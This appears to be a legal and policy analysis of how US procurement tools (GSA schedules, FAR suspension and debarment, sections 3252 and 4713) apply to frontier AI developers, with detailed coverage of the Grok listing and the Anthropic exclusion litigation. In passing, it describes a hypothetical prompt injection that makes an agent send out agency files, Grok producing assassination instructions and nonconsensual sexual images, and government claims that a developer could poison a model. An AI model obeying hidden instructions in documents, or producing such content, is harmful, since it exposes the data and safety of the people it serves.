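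GSA was more cautious at first and paused plans to offer Grok, according to Particle's *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, a summary of reporting by the technology magazine WIRED. GSA's leaders then told staff that the White House wanted Grok on the Multiple Award Schedule as soon as possible. After internal reviews, GSA changed its contract with the reseller Carahsoft to let any agency buy Grok 3 and Grok 4. In the same month, a leak made more than 370,000 Grok conversations searchable on the web, including some with instructions for an assassination.

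More than 30 advocacy groups asked OMB on 28 August to block federal use of Grok. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge gov to drop Grok* (2025) reported that most of them opposed much of what President Trump was doing but based their case on his own order against "woke AI". They argued that Grok didn't meet the order's requirement that agencies buy only truthful and neutral models. Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* added that the model fell short of the risk management practices OMB already required.

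GSA signed its 42-cent deal with xAI the next month. The groups wrote again on 29 October, and Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) complained that GSA had gone ahead despite the evidence in the first letter. OMB's memo on unbiased AI followed in December, but it let vendors evaluate their own models and applied weak scrutiny to existing contracts, as Hickok (2026) pointed out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. The memo therefore gave little help to the groups, who were objecting to a Grok deal that GSA had already signed.

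The second scandal came in January 2026, when users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. Arizona's attorney general opened an investigation. On 2 February, Public Citizen (2026) and its allies sent OMB a third letter asking it to suspend federal use of Grok. The letter quoted Elon Musk's description of Grok as "very dumb". Three weeks later, the Pentagon had an agreement to use Grok on classified networks. GSA was still offering Grok to every agency in November.

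There is no public sign that GSA or the Pentagon made any fix a condition of buying Grok. xAI restricted its image tool in January, but only after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. Those governments could cut xAI off from the public in their countries, a much larger threat than losing an agency's order.

Officials could defend their decision by pointing out that both scandals began with the consumer product on X, and that an agency's version can run with different instructions and filters. An employee summarising a report with Grok may never use the features that caused the scandals. Agencies that distrusted Grok could also ignore the listing. But GSA's pause suggests that its staff weren't sure the problems would be limited to X, and a Public Citizen advocate argued in a Yale Journal on Regulation essay that continued use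 conflicted with the government's own safety standards.

The episode shows how little the remedies matter when the White House wants the product. It doesn't show that they fail, because officials hardly tried them. GSA also had little money to withhold from xAI. If 400 agencies had each paid 42 cents, the total would have been $168. GSA could still have made a safety fix a condition of getting onto the schedule, since xAI presumably wanted the prestige and the future business, but GSA would have needed the White House's support.

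### How suspension and debarment work

The next step up is to exclude the company itself, under the rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026). The government is rewriting the whole FAR, and agencies have been following interim "model" texts in the meantime, but the exclusion rules remain largely intact. *Suspension And Debarment* (2025), by two former debarring officials, Robbins and Nguyen, found no major changes in the model text on exclusion, and the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 9 and 52 Model Text* (2026) keeps the existing structure. The government proposed its rewrite of Part 9 on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October. It has set no date for a final rule, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

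Agencies may exclude a company only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment". As Holland & Knight (2026) explain, exclusion is an administrative measure, even if companies experience it as a penalty. The official in charge must determine whether the company is "presently responsible", meaning whether the government can trust it now. A company that has reformed after misconduct can therefore stay eligible, though a single serious fraud can disqualify a company with an otherwise clean record.

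The process usually begins when an investigator or contracting officer refers a case to the agency's suspending and debarring official. The official may first ask for an explanation in a pre-notice letter, which does not exclude the recipient from government contracts. The process then follows one of two routes.

Suspension is an emergency measure that an official can use when there is "adequate evidence" of a cause, such as fraud, bribery or false statements, and immediate action is needed. An indictment counts as adequate evidence. A suspension lasts while an investigation or court case continues, but it must end after 12 months if no legal proceedings have begun, or after 18 if a prosecutor asks for more time.

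Debarment lasts for a fixed period, generally no more than three years. The official may debar a company over a conviction or civil judgment for offences like those above. Without a conviction or judgment, the official must prove the cause by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Causes that can be proved this way include a wilful failure to perform a contract, a history of poor performance, and any other cause "of so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects the company's present responsibility.

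A suspension takes effect at once, and a notice of proposed debarment has the same effect on new contracts as debarment itself, so in both cases the company is excluded before it can respond. It then has 30 days to do so. If it raises a genuine dispute about important facts, it can normally bring a lawyer, present witnesses and question the government's witnesses, though not when the case rests on a conviction or an indictment. If the facts of a proposed debarment are not in dispute, the official should decide within 45 days of closing the record, unless a suspension is already in force or there is good cause for delay.

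The FAR lists 17 factors for the official to consider before debarring anyone. Several concern whether the company reported the problem, cooperated, disciplined those responsible, and adopted or agreed to remedial measures, including any the government identified. Once the government has established a cause, the company has the burden of showing that it can be trusted. Exclusion can therefore produce a mitigation, because the company offers reforms to prove that it has changed.

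An exclusion by one agency applies throughout the executive branch. If the health department debarred a frontier developer, the Pentagon would also have to stop awarding it contracts, unless the head of the Pentagon or a delegate stated in writing the "compelling reasons" for continuing. Exclusions under the FAR also apply to grants and other non-procurement deals, probably including other transaction agreements, because the non-procurement rule covers almost every type of transaction.

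Existing contracts may continue unless the agency head decides otherwise. Without a written waiver, the agency can't add new work, exercise options, extend the contract or place new orders from the Multiple Award Schedule. The effect on a developer paid by the token would depend largely on how each agency had written its order. An agency with a large order running until next September could keep using the model, while one that placed a new order each month would have to stop when the current order ran out.

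Debarment would not remove a model from other companies' products in the way Defense Secretary Hegseth tried to remove Claude. A contractor needs a compelling reason to sign a subcontract worth more than $45,000 with an excluded company, unless the subcontract is for commercial off-the-shelf items. A standard software licence might qualify for this exception. Cloud access to a model is harder to classify, because the exception covers products and a lawyer could call that access a service. Either way, the contractor could keep using the model for its non-government business.

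The official can also choose how much of a company to exclude. The exclusion covers every division unless the decision limits it to certain divisions or "commodities", so an agency could in theory exclude a developer's coding agent and keep its chatbot. It doesn't cover an affiliate unless the official names the affiliate and lets it respond, so debarring xAI wouldn't automatically stop its owner, SpaceX, from launching military satellites.

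### Who gets excluded

Agencies exclude fewer suppliers than they used to. They reported 5,179 suspensions, proposed debarments and debarments in the 2014 fiscal year, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Suspension and Debarment by Numbers*. Bradley's *Suspension and Debarment Annual Report Key Takeaways* (2021) gives a total of 3,358 for 2019, including 1,199 debarments. Those official totals count each step separately, so a company that an agency suspends, proposes to debar and then debars in one year appears three times.

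The official figures also come out late. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee published its *Section 873 Report to Congress* for fiscal 2023 on the last day of 2024. Robbins and Nguyen therefore make their own count from the government's public list of exclusions, counting each company or person once. At the major agencies they follow, the number fell from 415 in fiscal 2024 to 258 in fiscal 2025, the lowest in their ten-year series (Robbins 2025). Robbins and Nguyen call this level "shockingly low".

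CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, reports a much larger figure for the same year. Its *Annual Report to the President and Congress* attributes 3,804 suspensions or debarments to its members' work. The figures differ at least partly because Robbins and Nguyen leave out some busy agencies, such as the Department of Homeland Security, whose exclusions have risen slightly since 2023.

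Small firms get excluded far more often than large ones. One reason is that agencies rarely want to lose a supplier they need, and a government-wide exclusion would impose that loss on every agency. Debarring OpenAI, for example, would take a working tool away from departments that had no complaint about it. Each of them could ask for a waiver, and after a few waivers the exclusion would have very little effect.

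Dependence is only part of the explanation, because large companies also have compliance departments and experienced lawyers, and can quickly make the reforms that count in their favour under the 17 factors. Robbins and Nguyen report that officials now often talk to companies before issuing a notice, and that companies improve their ethics programmes to avoid exclusion. Both now work at law firms, and contractors would prefer quiet talks. But if Robbins and Nguyen are right, the threat of debarment leads to some reforms that never appear in the yearly totals.

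### BP's suspension after Deepwater Horizon

BP is the clearest example of a large company accepting safety conditions to get back into federal contracting. Its Deepwater Horizon well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in April 2010. The explosion killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill. In November 2012, after BP had agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended BP entities from new federal contracts. The suspension covered 25 entities, according to Maritime Professional's *EPA Lifts BP Suspension and Debarment*. It left BP's existing agreements in place.

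The criminal case covered 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter, along with obstruction of Congress and environmental offences, according to the settlement published by EPA (2014). BP sued the agency in 2013 to lift the suspension. They settled on 13 March 2014, about 16 months after the suspension began.

This settlement was a five-year, 45-page administrative agreement that set requirements for safety and operations, ethics, and corporate governance. BP had to hire an independent auditor to review its compliance every year and report to EPA, according to Hart Energy, and EPA could take corrective action if the company broke the terms. BP also dropped its lawsuit, and in return it became eligible again.

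BP had a strong reason to settle that week. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA lifts ban on BP winning federal contracts* (2014) reported that the government was about to auction drilling leases on millions of acres of the Gulf. BP had produced 63.6 million barrels of oil there in 2013, worth more than $6 billion at about $100 a barrel. It needed new leases to keep producing there in the long run, and only the government could sell it the right to drill in federal waters.

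BP noted that the agreement included requirements from its plea deal and from a judgment obtained by the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the company would have had to make some of the reforms even without the suspension. Public Citizen said the government had let "a corporate felon and repeat offender off the hook". The yearly audit and EPA's power to act on a breach probably made it easier to hold BP to its promises. But the suspension came 31 months after the explosion, so it is a poor model for preventing an accident.

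For AI, the most useful feature of the BP agreement is that it covered how BP ran its operations, whereas a contract clause usually covers only what the government buys. A similar agreement with a frontier developer could require dangerous-capability tests before every release, checked by an outside auditor, and could require the company to withhold a model from all customers until it passed. The government could ask for this because in a debarment case it is deciding whether it can trust the company as a whole.

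The developer would have much less reason than BP to accept. A three-year exclusion would cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion, roughly a week's sales at its October rate, if its public-sector revenue stayed at the level it expected for 2026. Private customers might leave too, especially if the debarment were for fraud. Even so, a developer facing a long delay to a flagship model might prefer to lose its government business for three years.

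### Would a broken safety promise be a cause?

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests they will run and the safeguards they will add as their models become more capable. No agency is known to have tried to debar a developer for breaking one. An agency's ability to do so would depend largely on who received the developer's commitments and in what form.

The easiest case is a lie told to win a contract. Suppose a developer states in its bid that it tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, but internal emails show that nobody ran the test. The emails could be adequate evidence of a false statement, so the agency could suspend the company immediately. To debar the company for the false statement, the agency would need a conviction or civil judgment. Without one, it could try to prove under the catch-all that the lie made the company untrustworthy.

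Violating a framework could also be grounds for debarment if the contract required the developer to follow it. Deliberately skipping a required test might be a wilful failure to perform. Skipping it by mistake probably wouldn't be serious enough, particularly if the developer reported the mistake and ran the test late.

If the framework is only a document on the company's website, the agency has a much weaker case. Developers usually reserve the right to revise their frameworks, so a developer that wants to skip a test can change the document first without breaking a promise. The agency would have to rely on the catch-all, and the developer could reply that the government was punishing it for a policy choice.

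A state court judgment could help a federal agency debar a developer. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Under the FAR, an agency can base a debarment on a civil judgment from any competent court, and "making false statements" is one of the listed causes. A California judgment might so let the agency debar the company without proving the facts again. The developer would probably argue that "false statements" covers only more serious dishonesty, such as the crime of lying to the government.

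The government could remove much of this doubt by writing the consequence into its contracts. In 2026, after a presidential order that March against "racially discriminatory" diversity, equity and inclusion activities, GSA adopted text stating that a contractor that breaches the new clause on these activities may face suspension or debarment. A safety clause could include the same sentence. The agency would still have to follow the procedure and show that exclusion protected the government, but the company could hardly claim it had no warning.

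### Exclusion without the procedure

Officials sometimes bypass the debarment process and repeatedly refuse to deal with a company on the same ground, without giving it formal notice or a chance to reply. Lawyers call this de facto debarment. A single rejected bid normally doesn't count. Officials denied contracts to Old Dominion Dairy, which supplied milk to American bases in Japan, because they doubted its integrity, but they didn't tell the company why. In 1980 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond.

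The FAR overhaul may make such cases more common. Before every award, a contracting officer has to decide whether the bidder is responsible. Under the new model text, the officer must reject a bidder "without a clear indication of responsibility", and the company must provide that indication. Robbins and Nguyen warn that this raises the risk of de facto debarment and could let agencies use responsibility checks to pursue public policy goals.

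Such checks could also serve AI safety. An officer with doubts about a model could ask the developer for its test results and reject a bid without them. This is ordinary judgement when one officer does it for one purchase, but if the White House told every agency to reject the same developer for the same reason, the developer could argue that the government had debarred it without a hearing.

President Trump's February order against Anthropic came close to debarment, since he said the government would "not do business with them again". Unlike a formal debarment, the order had no end date and offered no hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier, but held that the wider measures violated the Fifth Amendment because the government gave Anthropic no process before imposing them.

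In July 2026 the President used the formal route against a different target, ordering a suspension and debarment investigation of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine over what he called "climate fraud" (Clark and Harvey, *Trump threatens National Academies with debarment*, 2026). Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science* (2026) reports that about 70% of the Academies' funding comes from federal grants and contracts, so exclusion would be devastating. Agencies would have to complete the required procedure before excluding them.

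Debarment cases normally start inside an agency. *In Law360, Trump Debarment Threat Calls for Targeted Defense Plan* (Callen and Robbins, 2026) advises organisations threatened directly by a president to start building a defensive record at once, for use with the agency and later in court. The President's words could be part of that record. The official who is supposed to weigh the evidence works for a president who has already announced the offence, and a hostile post makes it harder for the government to argue that it is acting to protect itself and not to punish the company. The Pentagon did not have to meet the FAR's tests for debarment in Anthropic's case, because it relied on the separate laws for supply chain exclusion.

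## Excluding a company as a supply chain risk: the Anthropic case

Supply chain exclusion keeps a supplier or product out of government systems because somebody could use it to harm those systems. Supply chain laws are mainly about what could go wrong with the product, while debarment depends on whether the company is honest and reliable. Congress had in mind threats such as a foreign intelligence service hiding code in a router. These laws let the government act faster than in a debarment and give the supplier fewer chances to object first.

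On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon used two of these laws to exclude Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic challenged the two exclusions in separate courts. A federal judge in California threw out one in August, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems.

### How sections 3252 and 4713 differ

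Congress passed section 3252 (10 U.S.C. 3252) in 2010 and passed section 4713 (41 U.S.C. 4713) in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains section 3252 at length in its August judgment. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, gives the definition of risk in section 4713. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) describes how a company can challenge an exclusion under section 4713.

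| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting the Pentagon's most sensitive systems from attack through a global supply chain | Protecting any executive agency's information technology |
| The risk | An "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
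| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and milder measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency may postpone in an emergency |
| Reach | Technology for national security systems, including subcontracts | The agency's technology purchases generally, including subcontracts |
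| Reviewing court | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Sections 3252 and 4713 both cover a supplier that hides code in a router so that a foreign government can switch the router off. They may differ on a company that sells software that refuses certain tasks and discloses this in the contract. To exclude that company under section 3252, the Pentagon has to argue that the company is an adversary that might subvert a system. Section 4713 applies to any person, not only an adversary, so the Pentagon can argue that the company might "manipulate" the product so as to "deny" part of its function.

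Section 3252 makes up for the lack of notice with checks inside the government. The Secretary must consult procurement officials, put the findings in writing, and tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's rules also call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

### From the ultimatum to the formal exclusion

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", or the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at the meeting and never suggested that its models were insecure. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

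At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, and called the company "RADICAL LEFT" and "WOKE". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted a statement accusing it of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with it, and said the decision was final.

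Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, set out the justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March, the next business day. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's red lines. He added that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

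Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The exclusion took effect immediately and had no end date. Anthropic had 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon, but it didn't see the reasoning behind the section 3252 designation until after it sued.

Other agencies had already started acting on the President's post. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The day after the post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude. Department of Homeland Security leaders told staff to set up firewall blocks. The agencies cited the President's instruction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern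 District of California found no documented supply chain concern about Anthropic in the government's records from before 27 February.

### What contractors could still do

The posts went much further than either law allows. Section 3252 gives the Secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' private business. Section 4713 is broader, but it too applies only to what an agency buys. The 2018 Act has a separate procedure for exclusion orders that can cover many agencies, but Wiley noted that the government had not issued one against Anthropic.

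The Pentagon's actual exclusion under section 4713 barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work but let them use it for other customers, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's April order refusing to suspend the exclusion. The table compares this exclusion with the posts and with section 3252.

| Activity | Posts of 27 February | Section 3252 | Pentagon's section 4713 exclusion |
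|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor builds Claude into a military intelligence system | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Contractor uses Claude in other Pentagon work | Prohibited | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Contractor uses Claude for a bank | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Military supplier sells computing power to Anthropic | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Civilian agency buys Claude | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed, unless that agency makes its own exclusion |

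Anthropic could lose much more revenue under Hegseth's post than under section 4713. If a defence contractor spends $10 million a year on Claude, including $2 million on Pentagon work, Anthropic loses all $10 million under the post and $2 million under section 4713. It could still lose the full $10 million under section 4713 if the contractor decides that running two AI models, and proving which one was used on each project, is too much trouble.

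Government lawyers later conceded in the California case that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider ban, and argued that he therefore could not have meant what the post said. But they refused to agree to an injunction against the ban, and by late August Hegseth had not withdrawn it. A contractor reading the post in March could not have known that the government would make this concession. Several law firms told clients they might be better off reconsidering their dealings with Anthropic.

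Technology trade groups told the court that contractors had ended contracts, frozen partnerships and begun to re-engineer products they sold to the Pentagon. The groups said contractors also didn't know what to do about existing work that Claude had helped produce. In the D.C. Circuit, TechNet and other trade groups argued that the Pentagon had in effect debarred a company without the required process. The government's change of position supports the groups' complaint about confusion.

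A ban without legal authority can still pressure contractors to comply. The California judge pointed out that the Pentagon, which has wide discretion over whom it hires, could enforce Hegseth's post by quietly declining to renew a contractor's agreement. The contractor might never learn the reason and would struggle to prove it in court.

### The California judge finds retaliation

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March over the posts and the section 3252 designation. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended all three measures. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

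In her final judgment of 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She first found that the company had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. She then required the government to show that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

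The government argued that it would have excluded Anthropic even without Amodei's public statements. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the exclusion came only after Anthropic refused a contract term. Government lawyers said a silent refusal would have created the same risk. They also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei's statements, which would be odd if it wanted to punish him for them.

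Lin replied that Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years, during which the government gave it a security clearance and praised Claude. The main change was that the dispute had become public. In his memo, Michael listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the reasons for calling it a threat, and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael's "very close" email, sent the day after Hegseth signed the designation, is also hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its models.

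Her evidence of retaliation is strongest for the posts. A department that only wanted to replace an unsuitable supplier would have had no reason to forbid a military contractor from selling computing power to Anthropic. The government's explanation is more plausible for the decision to stop using Claude, because Anthropic had refused a term that Hegseth wanted in every AI contract.

Lin ruled that, under the Fifth Amendment, the government should have heard Anthropic before acting against it. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit had held that the government must show a company the unclassified evidence against it before labelling it a security risk, unless there is a specific need for urgency.

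Notice would have been useful here because Michael's memo got an important fact wrong. It claimed that Anthropic could shut down a deployed Claude model, but Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut one down. To update a model, Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. Michael repeated the claim in a sworn declaration on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions.

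By the summer, the government's case was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Lin accepted that this was possible in theory but thought it equally possible for many other technology suppliers. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic.

That was not enough for section 3252, which Lin read as covering "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions" on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped the internal checks. Michael wrote the risk assessment himself, although the rules give that job to the under secretary for intelligence. An independent assessment might well have caught the mistake about shutting down Claude. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss milder measures.

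Lin found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation and Hegseth's directive set aside. But she rejected the company's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none at all.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the President, thought Judge Lin had given too little weight to the military's problem. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) agreed that national security should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But it objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's judgment allows, but it doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator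 needed to drop Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other exclusion

Anthropic's petition over section 4713 went to three D.C. Circuit judges, Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. On 8 April they refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They said the petition raised "novel and difficult questions" and that they had found no precedent that helped much in answering them. They left those questions open and based their refusal on the balance of harms, partly because they saw no evidence that the dispute had silenced Anthropic.

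Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That overstated the order, since the judges had not ruled on whether the exclusion was lawful and had expedited the case because Anthropic's challenge was substantial. They also told both sides to explain how Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery.

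On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion and quotes its main passages.

The majority started from the text of section 4713, which covers "any person" and so can apply to an American company with no foreign ties. As CCIA reports, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to behave in certain ways and declines to allow certain uses, so it may manipulate the product to deny a function. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

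Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch. The majority accepted that the company could not interfere with a deployed model but thought this did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Models soon become outdated, and the Pentagon would depend on how Anthropic chose to train each replacement to behave.

Lin had found no emergency in the same updates, since the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests it first. Her point is a good answer to the claim that the Pentagon had no time to give notice, but a weaker one to the majority's concern about dependence. Tests can reveal that a new Claude refuses a task, but they don't give the Pentagon a version that will do it.

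The majority also accepted that milder measures were not reasonably available. Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay and cost of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor. This reasoning makes the requirement easy to meet, because a complete ban is nearly always simpler than a partial one.

The majority found that any error in giving Anthropic notice had done no harm, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. It also found that the Constitution allowed the hearing to come after the exclusion because the government needed to act quickly. The weakness in this reasoning is that Hegseth had already publicly announced that his decision was final, so an objection had a better chance of changing his mind before the exclusion than after it.

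The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety was protected speech but found that this speech had not caused the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

Judge Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which describe hostile acts. She concluded from these words and the law's history in Congress that section 4713 is aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She wrote that, on the majority's view, a supplier willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable "poses not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

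The majority is more convincing on who the law covers. Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and courts usually assume that a change in wording signals a change in meaning. But Henderson's reading of "manipulate" is more convincing. If arranging a product so that it doesn't allow something is enough to count, then every spam filter manipulates an email system, and so does a licence that limits how many people may log in. Under that reading, the only remaining safeguard against absurd exclusions would be the finding that exclusion is necessary for national security, which courts are especially reluctant to second-guess.

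In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, the legal commentator Frazier (2026) also sides with Henderson on this point and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different exclusions. Lin dealt with section 3252 and the posts, while the D.C. Circuit is the only court that can review an exclusion under section 4713. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. If "manipulate" is as broad as the majority thinks, Anthropic could be a person who might manipulate a system without being an adversary likely to subvert one.

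Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, because Michael's reasoning lay behind both exclusions. But the judges considered different sets of actions. Lin looked at the designation together with the President's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, while the majority looked at a decision to remove one product from the Pentagon's supply chain. Most likely, Anthropic would have lost the Pentagon's business for its refusal alone, and anger at its public stance explains why the government went so much further. Neither a federal judge in California nor the D.C. Circuit has to follow the other, so only the Supreme Court could impose a single answer on both.

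For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, as GSA's autumn discount shows, and contractors can use it in their work for other customers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also claims that the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

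In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case, because it has overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided when Morse wrote on 20 November. Three cases are a small sample, though the disagreement between the judges and the importance of the question also make a rehearing more likely. A decision to rehear the case would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would remain in force unless the court suspended it.

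### Could the same power be used to demand safeguards?

An official who wanted safer models could threaten to exclude a developer under section 4713 unless it added a mitigation. Whether the law supports the threat depends on whom the missing mitigation would protect. Suppose an attacker could make an AI agent send out an agency's files by hiding instructions in a document. That vulnerability easily fits the definition of a supply chain risk, even on Henderson's reading, because a hostile person could manipulate the agent to extract data. The same is true of security so poor that a foreign government could alter a developer's model before delivery.

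The law is much less useful against dangers to the public. A model that helps someone culture a pathogen at home does not threaten the agency's own systems, so an official would have trouble calling it a supply chain risk. Releasing a model to the public before finishing its safety tests would not count either, unless the untested model made the agency's systems vulnerable. Even where the law applies, the developer could apply the mitigation only to the government's version.

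Within those limits, section 4713 could be a fairly good way to get a developer to fix a security problem. Before excluding a company, the agency has to find that milder measures are not reasonably available, and a working fix from the developer is such a measure. The developer could offer the fix during the 30-day notice period, before losing any business. But under the majority's "clean break" reasoning, an official who would rather exclude the company doesn't have to accept the offer.

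It is easier to use the power to remove a mitigation. Under the majority's reading, a safeguard that blocks a lawful military use can be the supply chain risk, whether it protects soldiers, the public or the developer's reputation. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument about American companies in its petition.

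OpenAI, for example, kept control of its filters. If one of them blocked a request that the Pentagon considered lawful, OpenAI would be arranging its product to decline a use, which is almost word for word the majority's definition. OpenAI might have a stronger defence than Anthropic because the Pentagon agreed to the filters, but the Pentagon had also bought Claude with Anthropic's restrictions in place. Google faces less risk because it reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks.

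Developers that want Pentagon business therefore have good reason to remove restrictions from their military models, or never to propose them. They have less reason to drop restrictions everywhere, because Section 4713 applies to what an agency buys. A developer can keep strict rules for the public while selling the military a more permissive model, as Anthropic already did with Claude Gov.

A large developer can also refuse the government's terms and accept the exclusion. Without Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, which the government no longer defends, the company loses only the Pentagon's own orders and what the Pentagon's contractors spend on Pentagon work. Anthropic can afford that loss, but a start-up that sells mostly to the military couldn't.

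The California ruling matters more to developers than its narrow legal scope suggests. The D.C. Circuit has made it easy for the Pentagon to exclude a company over an honest restriction, but how much exclusion hurts the company depends on whether officials can also scare away its private customers. Lin's ruling makes it harder for officials to do that openly. It protects developers less when a contractor privately guesses that the Pentagon would prefer it to use another model.

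## Legal limits on using purchases to set rules for a company

When buying goods and services, the US government can choose its suppliers and set its terms almost as freely as a private company can, a freedom the Supreme Court endorsed in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* in 1940. The government needs authority from Congress to regulate how a company runs its business, but those regulations apply whether or not the company sells to the government.

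A contract condition can blur this difference, because a company that wants the sale may agree to things that no law requires. Suppose an agency wants a frontier developer to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and to fix what it finds. The agency could attach any of these conditions to a purchase:

- a delivery test, which covers only the model the agency is buying
- a company-wide test, which covers every model the developer sells to anyone
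- a release promise, under which the developer releases no new model to anyone until the government agrees

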